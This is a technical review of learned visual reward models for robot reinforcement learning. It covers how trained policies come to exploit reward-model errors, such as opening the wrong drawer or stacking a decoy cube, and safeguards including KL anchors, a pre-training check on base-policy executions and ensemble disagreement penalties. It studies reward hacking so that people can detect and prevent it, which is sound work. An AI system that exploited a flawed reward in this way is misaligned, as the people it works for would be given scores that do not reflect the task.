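# Reward-uncertainty penalties and demonstration anchors for policies trained on learned visual rewards

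## Learned visual rewards and how policies come to exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behavior more common. Engineers have traditionally written the reward by hand, and they have to write a new one for each task. To teach a robot to put a bowl on a plate, they might combine the distance between the two with a condition that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. But a real robot, unlike a simulated one, often has no direct reading of the bowl's position, which this reward requires.

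A visual reward model is a learned replacement for the handwritten formula. It scores a robot's execution from images or video, usually given an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" or a picture of the goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that build such models using large pretrained networks. Robot developers use them to pick the best of several attempts, filter training data, stop a robot that is failing, and train policies. Training is the hardest of these uses because the policy keeps changing in response to the score.

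### What goes in and what comes out

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the reward model as a function R(o₁…o_T; c) → r₁…r_T, which takes a sequence of camera frames o and a task description c and returns one reward r per frame. Some models instead return a single reward for the whole execution.

The number a learned reward model returns can mean different things. Some models estimate whether the task is done, usually as a success probability. Others estimate progress, rank two executions, or predict how much time the robot still needs. A score of 0.8 can mean an 80% chance that the drawer is open in one model and that the job is four-fifths finished in another.

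*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that gives each complete execution a grade from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose grades after a test in simulation, where policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal. Policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did markedly worse, and five coarse levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

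### From human video to a million robot executions

Robot data is scarce and human video is plentiful, so some early reward models learned from videos of people. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier to tell whether two videos show the same task. The reward was the classifier's score for a robot's video paired with one human demonstration. Because human hands and robot grippers look and move differently, Chen and colleagues also trained on a small set of robot demonstrations, sampling robot and human clips in roughly equal numbers.

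Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, dropped the robot data altogether. Their method, HOLD, is history by now, but its mechanics are easy to follow and newer models still share its central assumption. They took 220,847 short clips of people handling objects, picked pairs of frames from the same clip, and trained a network d to predict the number of frames δ between them by minimizing (d(s_t, s_{t+δ}) − δ)². If people go about a task fairly directly, the time left until the goal is a usable distance to it. Given a goal image g, the robot's reward at each step is then

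r = −max(0, d(s, g) − d(g, g)) / T,

where s is the current camera image and T sets the scale. The reward is zero at the goal and otherwise zero or below. A second version of HOLD replaced the frame count with distances in a learned embedding. With that version added to a plain success signal, a simulated arm learned a pushing task from about a tenth of the experience that the success signal alone required.

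*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model (a network that reads images and text together) on more than a million task executions by people and 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates progress and success for every frame, and when given two videos it also returns a preference between them. The progress label for frame t of a successful demonstration is t/T, where T is the demonstration's length, so the labels are still based on elapsed time.

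Clock labels don't indicate failure, and the large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so developers create failure examples. Lee and colleagues paired videos with instructions the videos do not satisfy or cut successful videos short, producing 54,135 extra examples. Robometer also pairs videos with the wrong instruction, plays segments backward with falling progress labels, and includes real failed attempts. For the real failures, it trains the model only to prefer a successful attempt over the failed one.

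These models can be useful for training real robots. On a task that required a robot arm to put a bowl on a table, reinforcement learning with Robometer's output raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, while the same procedure with RoboReward reached 55%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, and the Robometer team ran the comparison.

### What training does to the score

Training of this kind usually starts from a base policy, which developers typically obtain by behavior cloning. This is supervised learning in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot with hand controls. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the robot attempts the task many times, the reward model scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward behavior that scored well. The algorithm maximizes the expected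 sum E[Σ γᵗ r_t], where γ is just below 1 and discounts later rewards.

That expression has no term for the drawer. The true outcome is what the robot did, measured independently of the reward model by a joint sensor, a simulator's internal state or a person watching. Exploitation is a rise in the reward model's score obtained through behavior that does not do the task. It does not require any planning by the policy. If one kind of failure scores higher than the attempts around it, the algorithm makes that failure more common, so the policy gets the high score more often and the next round of training reinforces the failure again. An error that barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore lead to a frequent failure in the policy.

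In HOLD, Alakuijala and colleagues trained the pushing policy on the learned distance alone. The arm quickly moved to its position in the goal image, and the policy ignored the puck. In the human clips, the arm's position is a good predictor of how much time remains, so a network trained to predict time can rely on it and neglect the object. Adding the simulator's success signal helped, but a real robot may not have that signal.

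RoboReward is a more recent example. In the bowl experiment, Robometer's developers saw RoboReward give its top grade to attempts that picked up the wrong object. That grade also ended the episode, so the policy received credit for the mistake. Wrong-object failures are hard for any visual model to judge because the policy performs the instructed action and only the object is wrong. The Robometer team had an interest in finding a rival's flaws, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reported the same weakness in Robometer in *CRITICHACK*, where wrong-object failures rose alongside genuine successes during training.

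The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy is KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ln(π/π₀)], the average over the trained policy's behavior of the log-ratio between its probabilities and the base policy's. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. In an invented example, a base policy opens the wrong drawer in 10% of attempts and the trained policy does so in 20%. The divergence for that outcome alone is 0.2·ln 2 + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04 nats, so a failure can double in frequency while the divergence stays small. But if the trained policy has any probability of doing something the base policy never did, the divergence is infinite.

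Many training methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. The optimal policy under this penalty is the exponential tilt of the base policy, which reweights the base policy's executions by the exponential of their reward. High-scoring executions become more common and low-scoring ones less common, regardless of their true outcomes.

### Scores that follow the look of progress

In their survey, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to measure how often visual rewards go wrong in ways that a policy could exploit. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each condition of a task was met and when it stopped being met, so the reference score drops if, for example, the robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled. The team then ran 27 evaluators on the videos, a mix of specialized reward models and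 general-purpose vision-language models.

The best evaluators judge finished executions well. When the team kept the tenth of executions with Robometer's highest final scores, all were full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. Scores during an execution are less reliable. The task state changed in 17,381 of the one-second steps, and in 1,702 of those it got worse. Robometer registered 26% of these setbacks and raised its score on the other 74%. RoboReward registered 4%. Both figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat, since the team had to interpolate their curves between sparse time points and RoboReward has only five grades. But no evaluator tracked setbacks reliably, including those that needed no interpolation.

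The scores largely track elapsed time. On executions where the task stalled, slipped back or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most cases. Value-order correlation, the field's usual metric, hides this because it measures whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. A control that reads only the time gets a perfect 1.000. Robometer reports 0.94 on its own test set of unfamiliar scenes. This shows that it orders frames well, but it is little evidence that the score would fall if the robot dropped the cup.

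Evaluators do worst on wrong placements. An image alone can show that an object was dropped, but a cup set neatly on the wrong plate looks like success unless the evaluator checks the plate against the instruction. No specialized model registered more than half of the 54 setbacks that followed a placement at a wrong destination. The models differed considerably, however, in how they scored 34 failed executions that either had the right motion but no effect or violated the instruction. Robometer gave 9% of these a final score typical of a success, while VLAC-8B, another specialized model, gave 72% such a score.

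These samples are small, and nobody in the study trained a policy on the scores. The 9% rate was measured on mistakes that robots happened to make on a particular set of tasks, whereas training steers a policy toward mistakes that earn high reward. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer barely distinguished opening the wrong drawer from opening the right one. A low average rate is a reason to prefer one reward model over another, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable on a given task.

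### Ignorance and confident error

The errors come in two kinds, and the difference decides which safeguards have a chance.

Ignorance is the reward model's error on executions outside the support of its training data (the set of situations that the data covers with more than negligible probability), where its score is close to a guess. According to the Robometer paper, such errors should be common, because exploration produces failures far from anything in training. A safeguard might detect ignorance by comparing the scores of several separately trained models, which should guess differently.

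The benchmark results are also discouraging when the camera view is missing. In 22 of the videos, the camera shows nothing relevant to the task. When the survey team asked seven general-purpose models whether each frame was closer to the goal than the one before, six answered yes on 55% to 99% of the steps in those videos. The prompt allowed only yes or no, which partly explains the result. The specialized models also had no way to report insufficient evidence, so anything that uses their scores receives an ordinary-looking number even for these videos.

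A confident error is a wrong score that looks normal, given in a situation that looks familiar. Tian and colleagues filmed a two-armed robot instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested gave high scores, which kept rising through the collision. They attribute this to the training data, in which signs of progress went together with success, so the models overweight those signs and barely penalize what a human evaluator would object to. On real executions that people had ranked, the three models agreed with the human order in 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% for tool use. Random guessing would give 50%.

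An ensemble may not help much with that. The three models in the study were built in quite different ways but made the same mistake about the lid, which suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness when they all learned from similar successes. Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer executions are a similar case, since the base policy was already producing them before reward training began.

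The two kinds of error are not perfectly distinct. A video of spilled nuts is in one sense unfamiliar, because such spills are rare in robot datasets. But nearly every pixel matches a successful pour, so a novelty detector that works on the overall image may not flag it. Whether an error counts as ignorance depends partly on which features the detector uses, so anyone who relies on one should test it on the specific failures they fear.

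### Three datasets that people confuse

Developers often describe a policy as staying "in distribution", which could refer to at least three distributions: the reward model's training data, the demonstrations the policy imitated, or the executions the base policy produces.

A reward may be trained only on videos of human hands, as HOLD was, while the policy is cloned from a few hundred demonstrations that a person recorded by teleoperating a robot arm. A strong penalty for departing from those demonstrations can make the policy's behavior almost indistinguishable from them, but every frame it generates still shows a metal gripper, which never appears in the reward model's training videos. No setting of the penalty changes that, because it measures distance from the demonstrations rather than from those videos.

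In HOLD's results, a reward model's performance on data similar to its training data was a poor guide to how well it trained the robot. Alakuijala and colleagues tried two network designs for each version of the method and ranked them by how well their predicted distances put frames of unseen human video in order. In both versions, the design that did better on human video did worse at training the robot. In the frame-counting version, the design with a rank correlation of 0.67 gave a better policy than the one with 0.71.

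The base policy's executions also differ from the demonstrations, even when the same robot produced both. A cloned policy makes small errors that carry it into situations no demonstrator visited, where it fails in its own ways. In the drawer task, the base policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts and succeeded in only 17.2%. A constraint that keeps the trained policy close to this base policy also keeps its rate of opening the wrong drawer close to 14.1%.

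A disagreement penalty addresses uncertainty about the reward by lowering it where several reward estimates differ. These estimates commonly come from an ensemble of separately trained models. An anchor is any loss term or constraint that keeps the trained policy near the base policy or the demonstrations. Common forms are a behavior-cloning loss that stays on during reinforcement learning and a penalty on KL divergence. A residual policy learns only a correction, usually a small one, to add to the actions of a frozen base policy. Anchors and residual policies both limit how far the robot's behavior can change. None of these safeguards measures the true outcome, so Luo and colleagues propose first scoring the base policy's own executions to see which failures the reward model already favors.

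## Testing the reward on the starting policy before training

Scoring the base policy's executions before training is useful only if the scores predict the effect of training. The main evidence that they do comes from CriticHack, an October 2026 preprint by Luo and colleagues. CriticHack recorded the true outcomes from the simulator's internal state, which the reward models had no access to.

### The drawer and stacking experiments

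In the drawer task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the middle drawer doesn't open far enough and the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. In the stacking task, the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and stacking a decoy cube instead counts as a wrong-object failure. The decoy is either blue or nearly the same red as the target. All remaining failures are classed as "other failures", and most of them make little progress.

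The policies are diffusion policies, networks that refine random noise over several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. Luo and colleagues first trained them on demonstrations and then fine-tuned them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. One training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts (5,040 in total) and adjusted all 251.7 million parameters of the network that refines the noise.

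In the main experiments, the policy received one reward at the end of each attempt. Robometer's reward was its estimated probability of success at the last of eight video frames. The reward from RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two RoboReward models, was its expected grade on the 1-to-5 scale, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but the simulator provided their reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of the required 54 mm. Any difference between a learned reward and the control is therefore due to the reward and not to training in general.

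The table gives the change from the starting policy's 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures, in percentage points over 512 test attempts.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

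These figures have 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 5 points on either side, so the control's 1.6 can't be distinguished from no change. The gap between Robometer and the control is much clearer, because wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in any control run. Three more runs of each kind on a second machine gave a similar result.

The training recipe in the third row comes from Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer. It gives the policy a small penalty at every step, adds Robometer's progress estimate, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes .6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. So Robometer can end an attempt early and reward the mistake. Liang and colleagues had found the same problem in RoboReward.

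Luo and colleagues also compared individual test attempts before and after training, using a second starting policy already partly trained against learned rewards. Over five Robometer runs, 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned attempts in which the robot had achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one.

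### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a commonly used research arm, with a cabinet of the same dimensions as the simulated one. They interleaved trials of the starting policy, three Robometer-trained policies and three control policies in random order, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for the control policies. Success rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer reward and 20.0% with the control reward.

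The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The effect is probably real, since every Robometer-trained policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy, but its size is uncertain.

All the training took place in simulation, so the robot trials show that the bad habit carries over to hardware, but not what would happen if someone trained a policy on Robometer's scores of real video. In the starting policy's real trials, Robometer also scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, with averages of .59 and .34, against .10 for all trials together. The .59 is a rough figure because it comes from only ten failures.

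### Why the accuracy check passes

Developers usually check whether a learned reward separates successes from failures on recorded attempts and whether the policy's success rate goes up during training. Robometer passes both tests on the drawer task.

The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and .5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850, which most people would consider good. It was .539 when wrong-object failures were the only failures included.

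Both numbers can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures, and F for all failures. Then

AUROC(S, F) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N),

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures, so λ is .17. Robometer's AUROC against other failures was .914, and .17 × .539 + .83 × .914 comes to .850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about .76. The easy failures dominate the average because the starting policy mostly fails in easy-to-recognize ways.

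With the second starting policy, the reward tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by that policy and the policies trained from it. The AUROC was .813 overall but .372 between successes and wrong-object failures, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

To find out why, they scored the same videos again with different instructions. Robometer's average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer was .68 under the correct instruction and .01 under "pick up the cup", so it clearly uses the instruction. But under "open the top drawer", the same attempts scored .75, higher than under the correct instruction and higher than the .60 for the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer. Robometer recognizes drawer opening but barely accounts for which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B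 made the same mistake.

This seems to conflict with a result from Liang and colleagues, who paired videos from unfamiliar scenes with the instructions for other tasks and found that Robometer matched videos to instructions better than competing models did. They credit this partly to the wrong-instruction examples in Robometer's training data. Both findings probably hold, because an instruction drawn at random from a million recordings will rarely name the same action on the neighboring object. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples of that mismatch to the training data.

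Lee and colleagues offer the best argument for relying on accuracy. They saved versions of a reward model at different stages of its training, trained simulated policies against each, and found that accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the final policies' performance at r = 0.83. The drawer results are compatible with this finding, because Lee and colleagues measured performance by success, and an accurate reward model did raise success in the drawer task. But its overall accuracy didn't show which kinds of failure would also become more common.

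### What training with a KL penalty converges to

The success check passes because success really does go up. To see why a failure can go up with it, suppose that training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here τ is a complete execution, r(τ) is its reward, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the price of moving away from it. A large β means weak optimization. Now define a candidate policy

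π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's executions, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β ln(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the best possible policy is π\*, the exponential tilt.

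*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents this result for language models, where an execution is a piece of text. It treats the base model as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. The algebra is the same for robots. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that act over many steps, without reinforcement learning. It draws many attempts from an unchanged model and resamples them along the way in favor of those that a learned value function rates highly. The analogy is useful because it shows that the tilt reweights things the model already does.

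To find out what happens to a class of executions c, such as wrong-object failures, add up the tilted probabilities of its members:

p(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)],

where p₀(c) is the class's share under the base policy and E₀ is an average over the base policy's executions. When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β],

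where r̄_c is the mean reward of the class and r̄ is the mean reward of all executions. The class grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean and shrinks if it is below. It makes no difference whether successes score higher still. If most attempts are low-scoring failures, successes and wrong-object failures can both be above the mean and both grow.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. They also show that it can fail under strong optimization, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. A behavior with a below-average mean score can still become more common if a few instances of it score extremely well. Luo and colleagues saw a related effect in robots when they trained a selector on top of a frozen policy and wrong-object failures displaced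 successes.

### A worked example

In the drawer experiment, 17.2% of the starting policy's attempts were successes, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% were other failures. Robometer's mean reward was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall, which implies about .18 for other failures. Successes are .32 above the mean and wrong-object failures are .29 above it, so the rule predicts that both shares will grow.

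If 1/β is 2 and every execution scores its class's mean, the weights are exp(2 × .64) = 3.60 for successes, exp(2 × .61) = 3.39 for wrong-object failures and exp(2 × .18) = 1.43 for other failures. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives .619, .478 and .985, which sum to 2.08. Dividing by that sum gives new shares of about 30%, 23% and 47%. The table shows the same calculation for stronger optimization.

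| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

An engineer who watches only the success column would see a policy that improves at every step.

This calculation ignores the spread of scores within each class. Training can also raise the average reward by favoring the better-scoring attempts within a class, which changes the shares less. Luo and colleagues included this effect by reweighting all 512 attempts individually, choosing β to match the rise in reward that training had produced. They calculated that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2.

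For the second starting policy, the calculation gave increases of 4.1 and 3.9 points, while the measured increases were 8.4 and 3.8. The directions were right, but the sizes were sometimes far off. One reason is that reweighting can only redistribute behavior the base policy already shows, whereas fine-tuning the whole network can also create new behavior.

### Which executions a failure competes with

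In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so its score should be compared with the overall mean. In the stacking task, however, the starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, which Luo and colleagues established by swapping the cubes. In one scene with the near-red decoy, the share of stacks that used the cube in the first position was .74 before the swap and .78 after it. If the policy learns to favor one position, it stacks more of whatever is there, so wrong-object stacks replace correct ones and their scores should be compared with those of correct stacks.

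Robometer happened to prefer stacks from the second position. With the near-red decoy, correct stacks averaged .73 from the second position and .55 from the first, while decoy stacks averaged .67 and .52. Before training, Luo and colleagues used these scores to make a prediction for each of three arrangements:

- **Target first, near-red decoy second.** Decoy stacks scored higher than correct ones (.67 against .55), so they predicted that wrong-object stacks would grow. The rate went from 20% to 69%.
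- **Target second, near-red decoy first.** Correct stacks scored higher (.73 against .52), so they predicted no growth. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.
- **Target first, with training on both near-red and blue decoys.** Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low, which made the target's position the better choice overall. They predicted no growth, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

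In the second arrangement, the decoy stacks scored .52, well above the .34 average for all executions, so comparing them with that average would have raised a false alarm. To choose the right comparison, an engineer has to know something about how the policy fails. An engineer who doesn't know could make both comparisons and investigate if either looks bad, though this would raise some false alarms.

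### The check, step by step

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure:

1. Run the starting policy once on the scenes that will later serve for evaluation, and keep the videos.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically. On a real robot, a person can do it by watching the videos.
3. Score every execution with the reward that training will use.
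4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean reward of the executions they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

In their studies, the check needed between 120 and 512 executions, few enough to label by hand. A single training run needed 5,040, and labeling all of them would defeat the purpose of a learned reward.

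Luo and colleagues correctly predicted the results of all nine studies they ran with full fine-tuning, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The table lists seven of the studies. The other two used a repaired version of Robometer's reward, for which they predicted no growth.

| Study | Mean reward, wrong-object | Mean reward, competing executions | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
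|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer (predicted afterward) | .61 | .32 | growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | .70 | .63 | growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy (predicted afterward) | .70 | .34 | growth | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | .67 | .55 | growth | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | .52 | .73 | no growth | 18% → 0% |
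| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy second | about .45 | .67 | no growth | 18% → 0% |

The size of the gap is a poor predictor of how serious the problem will be. The Robometer recipe had a gap of only .07, yet wrong-object failures grew as much as they did with the plain Robometer reward, whose gap was .29. The two rewards use different scales, and the training algorithm standardizes rewards before each update, so a small gap on a compressed scale can matter as much as a large one. Even a small gap in the wrong direction therefore deserves attention.

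### How far to trust the check

The check's record of nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four drawer studies in the table all concern the same mistake on the same kind of cabinet, and the same team designed the tasks, trained the policies and devised the check. Both tasks also include a distractor that makes the failure likely. In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open, and in the stacking task, half of the policy's 48 demonstrations show the decoy being stacked. The stacking predictions are the strongest evidence, because the team made them in advance and they differed between arrangements that looked almost alike. The work is still a preprint about two tasks, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

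The check also finds only failures that someone has thought to name. If an engineer sorts attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and everything else, a robot that knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer might count as a success. Similarly, some successful attempts in the drawer task also pulled the upper drawer open. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, including the successes, the increase under Robometer was 15.7 points instead of 10.9.

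The test can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 executions. With 512 executions, that chance falls below 1%, but a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts would still be missed more often than not. Training could make such a failure common if the learned reward scores it highly enough, and an average computed before training would not have included it.

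The engineer can find failures that don't yet have a label by sorting the starting policy's attempts by score and watching the highest-scoring ones, including those that count as successes. This takes little extra work because the videos and scores already exist. If several of the top attempts show the same mistake, that mistake should get its own label before the comparison in step 4.

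## Penalizing rewards where an ensemble of reward models disagrees

An advantage of a disagreement penalty over the check on the starting policy is that nobody has to name a failure and label examples of it. The policy trains on r̄ − λu, where r̄ is the mean of several reward estimates for the same execution, u is their spread, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one estimate is wrongly high and the others are not, the spread is large and the policy gains little from the error. The penalty therefore works only if the estimates differ on the executions that the policy would otherwise exploit, which depends on where the estimates come from.

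### Where the estimates come from

The most direct approach is to train several reward models separately, but this takes a lot of compute when each has billions of parameters. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Robo-Dopamine* that training their visual reward model on 128 H100 processors took about 8 days with 3 billion parameters and about 14 days with 8 billion. Training five of the smaller models would take more than 120,000 processor-hours. An ensemble also needs more compute to run, because every member has to process every video. Five models the size of Robometer would need about 40 GB of memory at 16-bit precision.

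Retraining the same pretrained network from a different random seed may not produce much disagreement either. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with language models, so its results apply to robots only by analogy. The team pretrained five copies of a network from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar text. But when one model picked the best of several candidate answers and the others scored its choice, the models that shared its pretraining gave much higher scores than those that didn't.

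This is a problem for visual reward models because they are usually fine-tuned from an existing vision-language model, as Robometer was. Five versions fine-tuned from the same starting network correspond to the less diverse ensembles in that experiment. Starting from different pretrained networks should give more variety, but the reward models would still learn from much the same robot videos.

Training several small output layers, or heads, on one shared large network takes less computation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) also describes a Bayesian version, which replaces the final layer's weights with a probability distribution. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train language models on a learned reward.) If φ is the network's internal representation of an execution and Σ is the covariance of the final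 layer's weights, the variance of the reward is φᵀΣφ. The large network runs only once per video, and the extra calculation takes very little time. Variance is high when φ points in a direction that the training data rarely covered, so the method can detect executions unlike the training data. But it can't detect differences that φ leaves out. If φ is nearly the same for the middle and upper drawers, every head will give them nearly the same score.

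A single model can also return a distribution over rewards instead of one number. PROGRESSOR, a model of task progress, does this and continues to refine itself during reinforcement learning. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that PROGRESSOR needs training data related to the task, which limits its use on new tasks. RoboReward already gives a probability for each of its five grades, so measuring its spread would take almost no extra computation.

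However, RoboReward's spread would not have helped much in the drawer task. Its average score for wrong-object failures was .95 on a scale of five grades from 0 to 1, spaced .25 apart, so it put at least 80% of the probability on the top grade. Because it was so confident in these errors, an uncertainty penalty would have done little to correct them.

The developer can also rephrase the instruction and compare the scores. This needs no new training, only one more pass through the model per phrasing, and it could reveal a score that depends on wording. It is less likely to reveal a wrong-object failure, because rephrasings such as "open the middle drawer" and "pull out the middle drawer" both contain "middle", the word to which Robometer gave too little attention. Luo and colleagues tested for this failure more directly by subtracting the score under an instruction naming the wrong drawer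 from the score under the correct instruction. The difference still ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

### Comparing forward and backward progress

Robo-Dopamine uses one model to estimate the robot's current progress in two ways. The model receives images of the start, the goal, and two moments to compare, and it predicts how much progress separates those moments. Measuring from the start gives a forward estimate Φ_F, and measuring back from the goal gives a backward estimate Φ_B. Tan and colleagues observed that the two estimates tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones.

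They offer an optional check based on this observation. With Φ̄ as the average of the two estimates, it computes a relative discrepancy

D = |Φ_B − Φ_F| / (Φ̄ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and converts it into a weight w = exp(−αD²). The tracked progress then changes according to

Φ_t = Φ_{t−1} + (w/2) · (Φ̄_t − Φ_{t−1} + ΔΦ_t),

where ΔΦ_t is the model's estimate of progress since the previous frame. When the estimates agree, w is close to 1 and the update goes through. When they conflict, w is close to 0 and the tracked progress stays where it was.

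Dividing by Φ̄ makes the check much stricter at the start of a task. In an invented example with α = 2, estimates of .55 and .45 give D = .2 and a weight of .92, while estimates of .15 and .05, which are just as far apart, give D = 1 and a weight of .14. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider accurate guidance most important early on. However, the policy can lose most of its reward signal when it still has the most to learn.

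The check matters more than its optional status suggests. Robo-Dopamine's reward at each step is r_gold + γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, where r_gold is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The two progress terms cancel over an episode, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so in theory they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But on a real robot, the model that estimates Φ also decides whether the task is complete, by checking whether Φ has reached .95. If it wrongly gives an execution .96, the policy receives full credit, and the theoretical guarantee only preserves the policy that is best under this faulty reward. The consistency check could prevent this only if the forward and backward estimates disagreed about that execution.

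Tan and colleagues' ablation compares the default procedure, which averages the forward estimate, the backward estimate and a running total of small steps, with each of the three alone. On three real-robot tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the running total, 65.7% for the forward estimate and 62.5% for the backward estimate. Combining estimates from one model therefore helped, probably because their errors partly cancel. The ablation did not test the check, so it does not show whether disagreement between the estimates identifies rewards that a policy would exploit.

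### Withholding reward when the match is poor

Yang and colleagues' reward model, RARM, estimates a robot's progress by comparing its behavior with a single successful demonstration of the task. It divides both into five-frame clips and looks for the demonstration clip that best matches what the robot has just done. That clip's position in the demonstration is the progress estimate. Yang and colleagues trained the comparison network on ordinary videos without reward labels, so a new task requires only one demonstration.

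The network always finds some best match, even if the robot is doing something irrelevant, so RARM adds a confidence gate. Each demonstration clip j has a threshold δ_j, which Yang and colleagues set by comparing the demonstration with itself. Tracked progress advances only if the match scores at least δ_j and lies further along than any earlier confident match. The policy receives a reward of 1 when progress advances and 0 otherwise.

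The clearest evidence for the gate comes from one successful and one failed attempt to fold cloth. Yang and colleagues added up the reward that each attempt would have earned. The failure earned half as much as the success with the gate and about 1.89 times as much without it. Counted the same way, the failure's reward was 88% of the success's under Robometer and 84% under Robo-Dopamine. The effect is large, but it comes from a single pair of videos.

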